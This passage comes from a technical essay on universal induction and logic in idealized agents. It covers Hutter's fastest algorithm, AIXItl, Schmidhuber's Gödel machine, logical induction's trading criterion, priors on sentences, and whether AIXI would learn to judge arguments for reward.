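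5 × t_p(x) + d × (the time needed to calculate t_p(x)) + c,

where d and c depend on p but not on x. The factor of 5 comes from the third process. To complete a program that takes T steps, it may have to begin a run of 2T steps, and all its runs up to then add up to less than 4T. At 80 per cent of the computer's time, 4T steps take as long as 5T would at full speed. Hutter could bring the factor down close to 4 by giving the third process a larger share, but no further.

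One of Hutter's examples is multiplying two n × n matrices. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps, and a known faster one takes a number of steps proportional to n^2.81. If some undiscovered method needs only a number proportional to n² log n, and a proof of this exists, Hutter's algorithm is at most about five times slower than that method on large enough matrices.

"Large enough" is a severe condition because the constant c is about 40 × 2^(L+1), multiplied by a term that grows with L², where L is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, c is more than 10^302 steps. Leonid Levin's earlier universal search has no such added constant, but it multiplies the running time by 2 to the power of the program's length and works only when a computer can check answers quickly. Hutter's algorithm does not need to check answers because it has a proof that the program is correct.

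Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, since for every program that solves them there is a much faster one. Hutter's bound is compatible with this result only because it is restricted to programs with proofs. Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that the algorithm's axioms also can't prove the algorithm correct. If the axioms were inconsistent, they would "prove" that wrong programs are right, and the algorithm would run them. A formal proof that the algorithm is correct would therefore prove the axioms consistent, which the axioms can't do.

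The algorithm counts as both the shortest and the fastest because the user can supply the shortest program that provably solves the problem, and adding the three processes lengthens that program by only a fixed number of instructions.

### The Gödel machine

In AIXItl and the fastest algorithm, the proof search never changes. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent that can replace any part of its own program, including its proof search. It starts with an ordinary method of choosing actions and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The axioms describe the machine's hardware, its initial program, the rewards, the resources computation uses and its designer's assumptions about the environment.

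The searcher looks for a proof that switching to a new program now has higher expected utility than carrying on with the present one, and the machine switches when the searcher finds such a proof. Carrying on includes the option of finding a better program later, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber therefore calls the change "globally optimal", assuming that the axioms are consistent. The new program may still not be the best possible one, because the proof compares switching only with what the present program would go on to do.

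Schmidhuber suggests that a Gödel machine could use AIXItl as its initial method. If the environment gives a reward every time the agent presses a lever, AIXItl receives none during its enormous proof search. A Gödel machine that starts with AIXItl may find a short proof that it should stop that search and start pressing the lever.

| System | What it has to prove | Effect of a proof |
|---|---|---|
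| AIXItl | The program never claims too much | The program joins those AIXItl runs in each cycle |
| Fastest algorithm | The program gives the right answers within a time bound | The program becomes a candidate to run |
| Gödel machine | Switching now is better than not switching | The new program takes over |

A Gödel machine ignores improvements that it can't prove are useful, and Schmidhuber accepts that in some environments it will never find a proof that justifies a change. He adds that humans can't do much either when no proof exists. But people often adopt improvements without proof, after trying them out.

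The proofs also don't make the machine certain about the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that proofs about the environment depend on an assumed prior. It classes the Gödel machine with other agents that maximize expected utility, except that the machine "requires proof instead of mere calculation". Schmidhuber also notes that real hardware makes mistakes, so a realistic Gödel machine would have to treat its theorems as true only with some probability. This fits Hutter's view of deduction as an idealized limit.

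### Whether a bounded agent needs deduction

There is a good case that proof search is only a convenience. Leike and Hutter describe a limit-computable version of AIXI that does not search for proofs. One can stop its calculation at any time and use the best action found so far, and the permitted error ε can shrink towards zero as the agent gets older. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* calls AIXItl "needlessly complicated" and reports that a simpler approximation converges to AIXI, while AIXItl does not. Hutter had expected AIXItl to converge too, "in some sense", as its limits grow.

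Katayama (2018), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, avoids proof search in another way. He describes environments in a programming language whose rules reject any program that could run forever, so an agent can run each environment program to the end. There are still infinitely many programs, but those the agent hasn't yet run have a small total weight, so they can change the result only slightly. Adding random digits to the weights prevents ties with probability one. The resulting agent needs neither a proof search nor a limit on program length, though the language's rules provide a small part of what a proof search would, by guaranteeing in advance that a program will stop. Practical approximations such as MC-AIXI-CTW use no proofs either.

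Even in AIXItl, the proofs are about programs and the mixture ξ. AIXItl finds them all before its first observation, so none are inferred from its observations. Hutter's claim that inference about the world is inductive therefore also applies to AIXItl.

The argument for deduction is that AIXItl's guarantee covers every program within its limits that has a proof, including programs with shortcuts nobody has thought of. Leike and Hutter's calculation gives no guarantee that the action is any good if one stops it early, and the agent may then be no better than the truncated one that plays bad chess. Katayama's agent has no limit on how long an action takes.

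Testing can't always replace such a guarantee. Schmidhuber observes that measuring a policy's lifetime reward would take the agent's whole life, so it could test only one policy, whereas checking a proof is quick. Proofs can also save computation. Hutter considers a short, slow program for the digits of π and a longer, faster one. If the short program is 100 bits long and the other 300, the short one has 2^200 times the weight but may take too long to run. If an agent can prove that the two programs have the same output, it can run the fast one and still use the short one's weight.

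An agent can also get evidence about programs without proofs. Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm keeps a change to the agent's program only while the measured rate of reward continues to improve. This is induction applied to programs, and it can miss a rare disaster. Another option is to admit only programs that calculate their reward estimates by adding up rewards found in simulations. The designer then has to prove only once that such estimates are never too high, and the agent proves nothing. However, the agent can no longer use programs that justify their estimates in some quicker way.

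A bounded agent can do without deduction, but it then gives up guarantees about programs that its designer didn't foresee and that it has no time to test, because induction never guarantees its conclusions. Even so, the best agent for a given computer might not spend its time on proofs. AIXItl is not that agent, since it may take 2^l times as long as the programs it competes with. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* states an unproven belief that designs able to find the best action given enough time may be poor starting points for agents with limited time. If that is right, AIXItl is a poor guide to how much deduction the best agent with limited time would use.

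## Uncertainty about mathematical statements

A reasoner with limited time can be unsure of a mathematical statement even when no information is missing. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Someone can know the program exactly and still not know its output, because they haven't done the calculation.

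Universal induction has no separate step for calculating, but it can treat mathematical facts as data. Suppose a teacher goes through a list of sentences in a fixed order and marks each one 1 if true and 0 if false. M predicts each mark before it appears, and its accuracy depends on the list.

### Truth values as data

The list "1 is prime", "2 is prime", "3 is prime" and so on has the marks 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1…. A short program prints them, so the bound on total error applies, as it does to any computable sequence. If the program is 300 bits long, the probabilities M gives to wrong marks add up to at most 208 over the infinite list, and M gives a wrong mark a probability above 1/2 at most 415 times.

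The bound depends on the program's length, not its running time. The list "digit number 10^n of π is a 7" also has a short program, although no computer will ever reach its hundredth entry. M still becomes almost certain of the right truth values.

Halting facts are harder to predict. If all programs are numbered and the nth sentence is "program n eventually stops", no program prints the marks for the list. The bound on total error therefore doesn't apply, and only something like the alien's device could supply the marks forever. A predictor's loss on a mark is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave that mark, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit. Dominance holds on any sequence, so M's total loss still exceeds that of any computable predictor ν by at most K(ν) bits, apart from a constant.

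Suppose a 10,000-bit program spends a limited time on each sentence, looking for a proof or a disproof. It settles 90 per cent of the sentences and gives the rest a probability of 1/2. This table ignores the constant:

| Sentences | Prover's loss in bits | Limit on M's loss | Loss from tossing a coin each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | about 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | about 10,000 | 10,000 |
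| 100,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 110,000 | 1,000,000 |

Coin-tossing is a very short program, so it gives the tighter limit on M's loss for short lists. Beyond about 11,000 sentences, the prover gives the tighter limit. After a million sentences, M has lost at most 0.11 bits per sentence on average, compared with 0.1 for the prover.

The prover gives probability 1 to whatever it proves, so a single false proof would make its loss infinite and the comparison useless. A more cautious version that gives proved sentences probability 0.999 loses about 1,300 bits more over the 900,000 settled sentences, but each false proof then adds about 10 bits to its loss.

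For halting facts, 110,000 is a very loose limit. To print all million marks, a program needs only some fixed instructions and the number of programs on the list that stop, which takes 20 bits. It runs the million programs side by side until that many have stopped, and the others must then run forever. If the instructions take 1,000 bits, M loses little more than 1,020. This limit holds even though nobody knows the number needed to write the program, and the program might have to run for longer than any computer could, because M includes a program for every possible number and doesn't penalize running time. The limit rises by only about one bit each time the list doubles in length.

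This works because running a program can confirm that it stops. Other mathematical facts can't be confirmed this way. Let Ω be the probability that a universal machine, fed random bits, eventually stops. Its binary digits are as definite as those of π, but no program can compress the first n of them by more than a fixed number of bits. M therefore predicts whether the nth digit of Ω is a 1 no better than a coin toss would, except for a constant. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) uses these digits to show that a universal predictor can fail on a deterministic sequence.

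### Rules that cover only part of the data

Mathematicians choose which questions to ask, and their choices may follow no computable pattern. A more realistic record therefore alternates between sentences and marks, and only the marks need to be predictable. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) studies this kind of problem. Its simplest example is a sequence in which every even bit copies the bit before it, while the odd bits are arbitrary.

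Comparing total losses doesn't show that M predicts the even bits well. Over 2,000 bits, a predictor that gives each odd bit a probability of 1/2 and copies the odd bits to predict the even ones loses 1,000. M can't lose much more than that in total. But if M partly predicts the odd bits and loses only 700 on them, the limit would still allow it to lose 300 on the even bits.

Lattimore and colleagues proved that M learns such rules anyway, provided that one rescales it so that its probabilities add up to one. Let f be a program that reads the record so far and either predicts the next bit or abstains, and that always finishes. If f is never wrong on a sequence and makes infinitely many predictions, the probability that the rescaled M gives to those bits tends to 1. The proof compares the weight behind a wrong bit with the weight behind the record so far:

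1. One can use f to find the first place where a program's output contradicts f.
2. A program that gets a selected bit wrong therefore also determines where to cut off its output, so it serves as a complete description of the record up to and including the wrong bit.
3. All the complete descriptions of a string x have a total weight of about 2^(−K(x)), and changing the last bit of x hardly changes K(x).
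4. Along any infinite sequence, M(x) becomes larger than 2^(−K(x)) by a factor that grows without limit, because M also counts programs that print x and carry on.
5. The wrong bit's share of the weight therefore tends to zero.

The theorem covers modus ponens. Let f predict the mark 1 for "B" whenever the record already contains "A" and "if A then B", both marked true, and let it abstain otherwise. If the marks are correct, f is never wrong. If such cases keep coming up, the rescaled M becomes nearly certain of "B" in them, however the teacher chooses the sentences, even though M has no built-in rules of inference.

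Without the rescaling, M can fail even on the copying rule. At some points in some sequences, nearly all of M's weight is on programs that print nothing more. Lattimore and colleagues build a sequence from such points and then double every bit. The probability of the correct copy doesn't converge to 1, because programs that print a bit once and then stop keep a share of the weight. The probability of a wrong copy still tends to zero, so the correct copy remains more probable under M.

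The theorem does not cover halting facts. A program can run each entry and predict 1 if it halts, but if the entry runs forever, the program never reaches the decision to abstain. Lattimore and colleagues suspected that the theorem fails for rules like this. They also left open how fast M learns a rule and whether the result extends to rules that involve chance.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) answers the last two questions for a relative of M. The new predictor can consult a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. Its mixture can therefore include a hypothesis that follows the rule where the rule applies and repeats the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. This hypothesis and the predictor have identical losses on the arbitrary bits, so their total losses differ only because of the selected bits.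 On any sequence that obeys the rule, the predictor's total loss on the selected bits is therefore at most the length of the rule plus a constant. The argument fails for ordinary M because its forecasts are only limit-computable, and a hypothesis that repeats them isn't in its mixture.

Kusum also covers rules that give only a probability, or only a range such as "between 60 and 80 per cent". The predictor's forecasts approach the permitted range with probability one. How ordinary M handles rules that involve chance remains an open question.

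### What predicting the marks leaves out

M assigns probabilities to the marks it may see next. If Goldbach's conjecture came next on the list, M would predict what the teacher would write rather than whether the conjecture is true. If the teacher is a theorem prover that writes 0 whenever it fails to find a proof, M will learn to predict when the prover fails.

The probabilities M assigns to related sentences also don't have to be consistent. Suppose the record contains neither φ nor "not φ", and the teacher might ask about either one next. M could give each a probability of 0.6 of being true. The laws of probability don't rule this out, because the two forecasts are made after different records. The rule that a sentence and its negation get opposite marks helps only once one of the two has appeared in the record.

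M also doesn't model a reasoner who hasn't finished calculating. For example, a person who can't calculate the 10^100th digit of π should assign a probability of about 10 per cent to its being a 7, but M, given enough of π's digits, assigns a probability close to 0 or 1.

Ordinary probability theory can't fill this gap, because it requires anyone who is certain of the axioms to be certain of everything that follows from them. Garrabrant and colleagues trace awareness of this problem at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

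### Probabilities on sentences

Hutter has worked on giving probabilities to sentences directly. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, ask what probability a sentence should have, given the probabilities of some others. They want an answer that allows learning from experience and reduces to deduction when all the given probabilities are 0 or 1. The probabilities obey the usual axioms, but two further conditions do most of the work:

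- The Gaifman condition: the probability that everything has some property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n objects the language can name all have it.
- The Cournot condition: a sentence has a positive probability if it is true in at least one separating model, which is roughly a model where any two different functions differ on some object that the language can name.

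The theorem is that a probability distribution satisfies both conditions exactly when it can confirm every universal law that has a separating model. "Confirm" means that the probability of the law tends to 1 as more and more of its instances turn out true. One direction follows from the definition of conditional probability. Because the law implies its instances,

P(law | first n instances) = P(law) / P(first n instances).

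By the Gaifman condition, the denominator falls towards P(law). By the Cournot condition, P(law) isn't zero, so the ratio tends to 1. With made-up numbers:

| | P(law) | Limit of P(first n instances) | Limit of the belief in the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| The Gaifman condition fails | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| The Cournot condition fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, some belief remains that every named object obeys the law but an unnamed object breaks it, and no observation of named objects can remove that belief. In the last row, the first n instances have a positive probability for every n, but the law has probability 0 and stays there however many instances turn out true. Hutter and colleagues also describe a prior that treats the colour of each raven as an independent coin toss. Under this prior, the next raven is black with probability 1/2 however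 many black ravens have appeared, and the probability that a non-black raven exists stays at 1. They conclude that a good prior has to take general laws into account from the start, even if it will be used only to answer questions about individual ravens.

One can show that both conditions can hold together by listing all the sentences that have separating models, choosing such a model for each, and giving the models positive weights that add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is then the total weight of the models in which it is true.

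This is a good theory of learning about ravens, but it leaves no uncertainty about arithmetic. Suppose an agent is certain of the basic axioms for the whole numbers and can name every number. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, each of its instances follows from the axioms, so any finite number of them together have probability 1 before the agent has learned anything. The conjecture then also has probability 1, by the Gaifman condition. Repeating the argument for more complicated statements gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1, including those about which programs stop.

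Such a prior is even further from being computable than M. A program can approximate M's predictions in the limit, but Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 2013 proof by Will Sawin and Abram Demski that no program can do the same for the prior of Hutter and colleagues. Hutter and colleagues themselves call the agent they sketch "fictitious".

Demski's own logical prior, also from 2012, gives up some of this power so that it can be approximated. It draws sentences at random, with simpler ones more likely, and adds each to a growing theory unless the sentence contradicts the theory so far. A sentence's probability is the chance that the finished theory includes it. If φ is four times as likely to be drawn as "not φ", and no other sentence affects either, φ has a probability of 4/5, because whichever is drawn first excludes the other.

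No program can always tell whether a theory is consistent, but a program can assume that it is until a contradiction turns up, so the estimates settle in the limit. Until then they may be very poor. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that coherence in the limit would allow a reasoner to be certain that a program outputs 0 on some input, and also certain that it outputs 1, until the program finishes. A good reasoner would see much earlier that both can't be true.

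### The trading criterion

Logical induction is an attempt to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or disproved. By day n, a theorem prover running in the background has proved a finite set of theorems, for example all those with proofs of at most n characters. Each day the reasoner publishes a probability for every sentence, and Garrabrant and colleagues treat these probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence φ pays 1 dollar if φ is true, so a probability of 0.3 means anyone can buy or sell the share for 30 cents.

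A trader is a rule that turns the day's number and the history of prices into orders to buy and sell. A trader's holdings on day n have a value under each assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes the theorems proved so far true. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion if it is not exploited by any trader whose orders for day n can be computed in time polynomial in n.

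Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover needs 100 days to prove the sentence, the trader risks about 50 dollars. After that, every share is known to be worth a dollar. By day 1,000 the trader is 500 dollars ahead and still gaining, so a market with this price fails the criterion.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "φ or ψ" is a theorem but neither φ nor ψ is. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost 5 dollars. At least one of the two sentences is true, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars together. Prices that prevent this exploitation have to reflect the connection between φ and ψ, even though neither will ever be settled.

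A trader's orders must depend continuously on prices. Otherwise, a sentence equivalent to "this sentence's price is below 50 cents" might have no price at which trading settles. The sentence is true below 50 cents, so everyone should buy it, and false at 50 cents or more, so everyone should sell. If a trader's orders change gradually, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

This is also the idea behind the algorithm:

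1. Go through the list of efficient traders, and take more of them into account each day.
2. Combine their orders into those of a single "supertrader".
3. Find prices at which the supertrader has no wish to trade, and publish them as the day's probabilities.
4. Add the next theorems from the prover, and repeat.

A program can carry out every step. The supertrader has a role similar to that of the universal mixture M, which averages over all programs as hypotheses about the data. This algorithm instead combines all efficient ways of finding fault with its prices.

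### What follows from the criterion

Every price converges, because if the price of φ kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep profiting forever by buying at 40 and selling at 60. The limiting prices are coherent probabilities, in which theorems have probability 1 and contradictions have probability 0.

The more useful results concern what happens before the limit. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms don't prove that it always does. For each n, the sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down and can be proved by running the program, but the run might take far more than n days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any list of theorems that can be written down quickly, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 1. They compare this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after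 checking enough of the earlier ones.

If the truth of a series of sentences shows no pattern that an efficient trader could use, the prices tend to the frequency with which such sentences are true. For sentences of the form "digit number k of π is a 7", with k growing so fast that nobody can predict the digits, the probability approaches 10 per cent. Once the theorem prover reaches a particular digit, the price of the sentence about it moves to 0 or 1.

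Calibration is harder to guarantee. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the sentences in a block say that the same unpredictable digit of π is even. The right price for each sentence is 50 cents, but after a very long block of truths the record looks badly calibrated. The criterion guarantees that, among sentences priced near 80 cents, the share that are true is near 80 per cent infinitely often, and stays near 80 per cent in the long run if it converges. Kusum gets full convergence of the weighted average error on every sequence, because that predictor receives each outcome before making the next prediction.

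Garrabrant and colleagues describe logical induction as a Solomonoff-style approach. They prove that if the language is extended with new sentences about which the axioms imply nothing, such as "the first observation is a 1", the limiting prices give any series of observations at least a fixed fraction of the probability that M gives it. The reverse is not true. A logical inductor that could run forever would therefore predict observations at least as well as M, apart from a constant. This guarantee does not cover the prices on any particular day.

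The limiting price of a true law is not always 1. If probabilities are coherent in the limit and a program can approximate them, they can't also satisfy Gaifman's condition that belief in a law approaches certainty as its instances are verified. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but the axioms don't prove it, its price converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, even though every instance can be proved.

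| | What receives a probability | Can a program calculate it? | Does every true law of arithmetic reach probability 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff prior | The next symbol | In the limit | It has no probabilities for laws of arithmetic |
| A prior with the Gaifman and Cournot conditions | Every sentence | Not even in the limit | Yes |
| Demski's logical prior | Every sentence | In the limit | No |
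| Logical induction | Every sentence on every day | Yes, for each day | No |

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing time, and the theorems hold only after a number of days that may be enormous. It also isn't a decision rule, so an agent that needs to know one fact by tomorrow can't use it to choose which calculations to run overnight.

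Logical induction also relies on deduction. The theorem prover supplies the facts that determine which traders were right, much as observations decide between M's hypotheses. The algorithm uses these results to work out inductively which unproved sentences to believe.

### Whether logical uncertainty needs its own theory

Demski and Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that a theory leaves out the part a real agent finds difficult if it starts from a reasoner who already knows everything its beliefs imply. An agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world it reasons about, so it can't work out all those implications.

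The alternative is to keep M as the ideal and treat logical uncertainty as one of the drawbacks of approximating it. This fits Hutter's description of M as a gold standard, and it has some appeal now that people study trained networks as approximations to M, as *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) does. Sterkenburg notes that attempts to understand deep learning have made Solomonoff induction more visible again.

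There is a good case for this view when the answers arrive promptly, because a reasoner can then make sensible predictions without a new criterion of rationality. It could mix a thousand fast methods for guessing whether sentences are true, giving them equal weights. By the same argument as for M, it would lose at most 10 bits more than the best of the thousand on any list of sentences. It would also assign sensible probabilities to the distant digits of π. No fast method can calculate these digits, so the best method in the mixture might well be to give 7 a probability of 10 per cent, and the mixture would learn to do the same.

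The case is much weaker when the answers arrive late or never, as is typical of the statements mathematicians care about most. The mixture shifts its weights only when it sees an answer. If the answers for today's sentences are a century away, nothing in the method penalizes assigning probability 0.6 to each of φ and "not φ". The trading criterion does penalize it, because a trader can sell both shares for a total of 1.20 dollars and will never owe more than 1 dollar. Approximating M for longer doesn't solve this. The intermediate values are stages of a calculation, and the theory gives no reason to treat them as reasonable beliefs.

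A separate theory therefore seems necessary for statements whose answers don't come promptly, although the main idea of the best one so far comes from Solomonoff. Kusum's results strengthen the case against a separate theory by showing that universal induction can learn partial rules and stay calibrated without a trading criterion. But they rely on an oracle and on seeing every outcome before the next prediction, and neither is available to a mathematician working on an open conjecture.

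## Whether AIXI would learn logic because it earns reward

Hutter conjectures that AIXI learns to reason logically if, or because, this helps it to collect reward. "Reason logically" could refer to what AIXI does, what it believes or how it makes its choices:

- AIXI acts as a good logician would. For example, it accepts valid arguments and rejects invalid ones when its reward depends on this.
- The programs with most of the weight in AIXI's mixture contain rules of inference.
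- AIXI uses such rules to choose its own actions.

None of these implies the others. Someone who knows that an argument is invalid may still call it valid if they expect punishment for disagreeing, and someone who has memorized the answers can give them without knowing any rule.

Hutter came close to drawing these distinctions in 2003. He observed that AIXI has to find short programs for the environment's behaviour, while AIXItl has to find short programs for acting. He thought that analysing either kind of program might reveal other AI methods in them, but called this "pure speculation at this point".

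### AIXI's way of choosing never changes

AIXI can't learn to choose its actions by rules of inference, because its way of choosing is fixed. In every cycle, it uses the same formula to find the action with the highest expected reward. Experience changes the history that enters the formula, and therefore the weights of the programs, but not the formula itself. After a million logic puzzles, modus ponens could appear inside the programs in the formula, but AIXI would still choose by averaging and maximizing.

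Unlike AIXI, an agent with limited time and memory can change how it chooses actions as it learns. AIXItl always begins with the same search through proofs, but the programs it selects may choose actions by any method, including logical inference. In a neural network, training changes the calculations that produce the output.

Limited agents also have a reason to use general rules that doesn't apply to AIXI, which never runs out of space. An agent with 10,000 bits of memory can store the answers to at most 10,000 yes-or-no questions, while a general method for answering them might take up only a few hundred bits. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) compare AIXI with agents that are part of the world they act in. They prove that such an agent always has limited capacity, which it can use either to make its behaviour more complex or to make that behaviour more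 predictable. In their experiments, which tested continual learning and not logic, deep nonlinear networks struggled to keep adapting. A limited agent may therefore never find a compact rule, even when it needs one.

### Telling valid arguments from invalid ones

An example makes it easier to judge whether AIXI's beliefs could come to include logic. Suppose that in each cycle the environment shows some premises and a conclusion, and the agent has to say whether the conclusion follows, yes or no. The environment then shows the right answer and gives a reward of 1 if the agent's answer matches it. Every argument is new, and about half are valid, in no simple order. For example, the right answer is yes for "if A then B; A; therefore B" and no for "if A then B; B; therefore A".

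Consider two programs that fit everything so far. One contains a table of the answers, which grows by one bit per case. The other contains a validity checker, which works out each answer from the premises and the conclusion. Suppose the checker takes 200 bits, however many cases there are. Both programs must also produce the arguments, but that part is equally long in both, so it doesn't affect the odds.

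After n cases, the odds in favour of the checker are 2^(n − 200) to 1. The table says nothing about the next case, since a table that continues with "yes" is as long as one that continues with "no". If these were the only two possibilities, AIXI's predictions would develop like this:

| Cases seen | Odds, checker to table | Probability given to the next right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 to 2^100 | 50% |
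| 190 | 1 to 1,024 | 50.05% |
| 200 | 1 to 1 | 75% |
| 210 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.95% |
| 220 | about 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.99995% |

AIXI seems to have learned nothing for the first 190 cases, but after 210 it is almost always right, because each case doubles the odds it gives the correct hypothesis.

The million-to-one lead comes later if the answers are lopsided or the checker is longer. If only one argument in ten is valid, a compressed table needs about 0.47 bits per case, and the lead comes after 469 cases. If the answers are evenly split but the universal machine is one on which the checker takes 10,000 bits, the lead comes after 10,020 cases. For any fixed length of checker, the table eventually becomes longer, provided no other short program predicts the answers.

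The proof game was harder to learn because a random string is almost never a proof, so an agent that guessed would see only zeros. In this example, the right answer appears after every case, whatever the agent says. The checker would gain weight just as quickly if the environment gave no reward. AIXI therefore learns to recognize valid arguments here from the answers it is shown, and reward only gives it a reason to use what it has learned.

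### Whether the checker contains rules of inference

A program that always gives the right answer about whether an argument is valid doesn't need to contain modus ponens or any other rule of inference. For arguments built from "and", "or", "not" and the "if" of logic textbooks, it can use truth tables. It lists every combination of true and false for the basic statements, and classifies an argument as valid if the conclusion is true in every combination that makes all the premises true.

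The truth table for "if A then B; A; therefore B" has four rows. Both premises are true only in the row where A and B are both true, and the conclusion is true there, so the argument is valid. For "if A then B; B; therefore A", both premises are also true in the row where A is false and B is true, but the conclusion is false there, so the argument is invalid.

Another checker might search for a derivation with rules such as modus ponens and answer yes when it finds one. With a complete set of rules and a long enough search, it gives the same answers as the truth tables. Observations then cannot change the two checkers' relative weights, which depend only on their lengths and therefore on the choice of universal machine. Speed does not affect the weights either. The truth table for an argument with 100 basic statements has about 10^30 rows, too many for a real computer to check one by one,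 but this does not lower the truth-table checker's weight in AIXI's mixture.

So the example supports the claim that AIXI would learn to predict which conclusions follow from which premises, but not the claim that its leading programs would contain rules of inference. The second claim is more plausible for the richer logic of "all" and "some". No program can decide in every case whether an argument in this logic is valid, so a computable teacher must use some limited method, such as searching for proofs up to a certain length. The shortest description of such a teacher probably contains the rules it uses.

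AIXI could also acquire programs with rules of inference because people in its environment reason. Modeling how mathematicians argue helps predict what a mathematician will write next, so such programs could gain weight even if AIXI never earned reward by judging an argument itself.

### Hutter's argument about a teacher's examples

To give the right answers as well as predict them, AIXI must also learn that its reward depends on its answer. Hutter comes closest to arguing that it would in his account of supervised learning. A teacher shows the agent pairs that stand in some relation, such as an object and its colour. Sometimes the teacher leaves the second half blank, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for filling it in correctly. For logic, the pairs would be arguments and verdicts. Hutter's main idea, as in the proof game, is that short programs for the examples contain the relation, so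 the agent needs rewards only to learn to fill in the blanks. He thinks this takes little reward because a program that already contains the relation needs only a few more instructions to find a second half that fits the incomplete pair. The length of these instructions doesn't depend on how complicated the relation is.

Hutter describes the extension as something the agent invents. By AIXI's definition, the extension is part of a hypothesis already in the mixture, namely that the reward is 1 if the answer fits the relation.

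Suppose the extension takes 30 bits. A teacher first shows AIXI 220 arguments with their verdicts and gives no reward, which makes the 200-bit checker far more probable than a table of the verdicts. The teacher then starts asking questions. If AIXI's first answers are right about half the time, a table of rewards grows by one bit per question, and the extension becomes a million times more probable than the table after about 50 questions. Without the examples, the rewards would have to supply the evidence for all 230 bits, which would take at least 250 questions.

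Two parts of this argument are secure. By the theorems on universal prediction, AIXI's predictions of the examples converge on the right ones if the examples come from a computable source. The extended program also exists, and its extra length is fixed, because one can write it down.

The claim that the dominant programs contain the relation is only plausible. Hutter reasons that a short description of many examples will resemble a Huffman code, which compresses data by giving common items short codes and rare items long ones. Such a code depends on how likely each example is, and therefore on the relation, so he expects the dominant programs to contain it "in some way". He also has to assume that the agent's actions, which the programs receive as input, don't affect this. He calls that assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

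Even if the assumption is right, the program must contain the relation in a form that a short extension can use. If a teacher always goes through the same textbook in the same order, the shortest program for the examples might reproduce the textbook instead of working out verdicts from arguments. It would then be useless for a question that isn't in the book.

In 2003, Hutter presented the argument as "some motivation" for thinking that AIXI uses a teacher's examples. By 2012, he was writing that "one can show" that AIXI will listen to an informative teacher. The earlier wording describes the argument better.

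### What Hutter proved about rewarded answers

Hutter proved a theorem about a simpler task, in which the agent guesses the next bit of a computable sequence and earns a reward of 1 when it is right. If the agent looks only one cycle ahead, it makes at most about 2^K wrong guesses, where K is the length of the shortest program for the sequence. This bound is finite, so the agent eventually stops making mistakes.

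For a 200-bit sequence, however, 2^K is about 10^60. On the same sequence, the Solomonoff prior gives more than half its probability to a wrong symbol at most 277 times. This limit is much lower because every mistake in pure prediction eliminates programs with at least half of the total weight. When rewards are the only feedback, a program in the mixture can predict unrelated rewards for "yes" and "no", so seeing "yes" fail doesn't immediately show that "no" would have succeeded. Hutter's proof therefore guarantees only that each mistake eliminates at least one program.

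Hutter had "the strong feeling (but only weak arguments)" that the true limit is proportional to K. He had tried and failed to construct a sequence on which the agent makes more mistakes than that. Nine years later, he still described the rigorous results on rewarded prediction as weak and limited, and called this curious, since prediction is one of AIXI's two main ingredients. The calculation with 220 cases doesn't supply a rigorous result, because it compares only two programs and a proof would have to deal with all the others as well.

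### A prior that discourages the right answer

For an agent that looks further ahead, even the weak theorem does not apply, and a dogmatic prior can prevent AIXI from ever giving logical answers. Suppose the universal machine gives a large weight to the hypothesis that the first "no" leads to zero reward forever. AIXI then answers "yes" to every argument and, because half of them are valid, earns about half the available reward. That is enough to keep it from risking a "no".

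AIXI continues to see the right answers. The checker comes to dominate its predictions as before, because the punishing hypothesis can make the same predictions as long as AIXI says "yes". AIXI can therefore predict the correct verdict on every invalid argument and still call the argument valid.

The exploring agents overcome this obstacle, but they run the usual risk that the punishment is real. If it isn't, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq would all eventually answer "no", receive no punishment, and go on to answer correctly.

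The obstacle also depends on hypotheses in which a single action has permanent consequences. Hutter describes an agent that searches for the lowest value of an unknown function by trying inputs one at a time. Its mixture contains only functions, so a bad guess gives one poor result and has no further effect. Hutter reports a proof that this agent, given a long enough horizon, tries every input if there are finitely many. AIXI has no such guarantee because its mixture is much broader.

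### When logic doesn't pay

Reward may also never depend on logic. An agent that earns its reward by finding the best of ten slot machines never needs to judge an argument. AIXI's definition still accounts for what its hypotheses about the machines imply, but the rewards don't favour explicit reasoning about statements. Exploration doesn't change this, because the exploring agents approach the best achievable reward, which doesn't require logic here.

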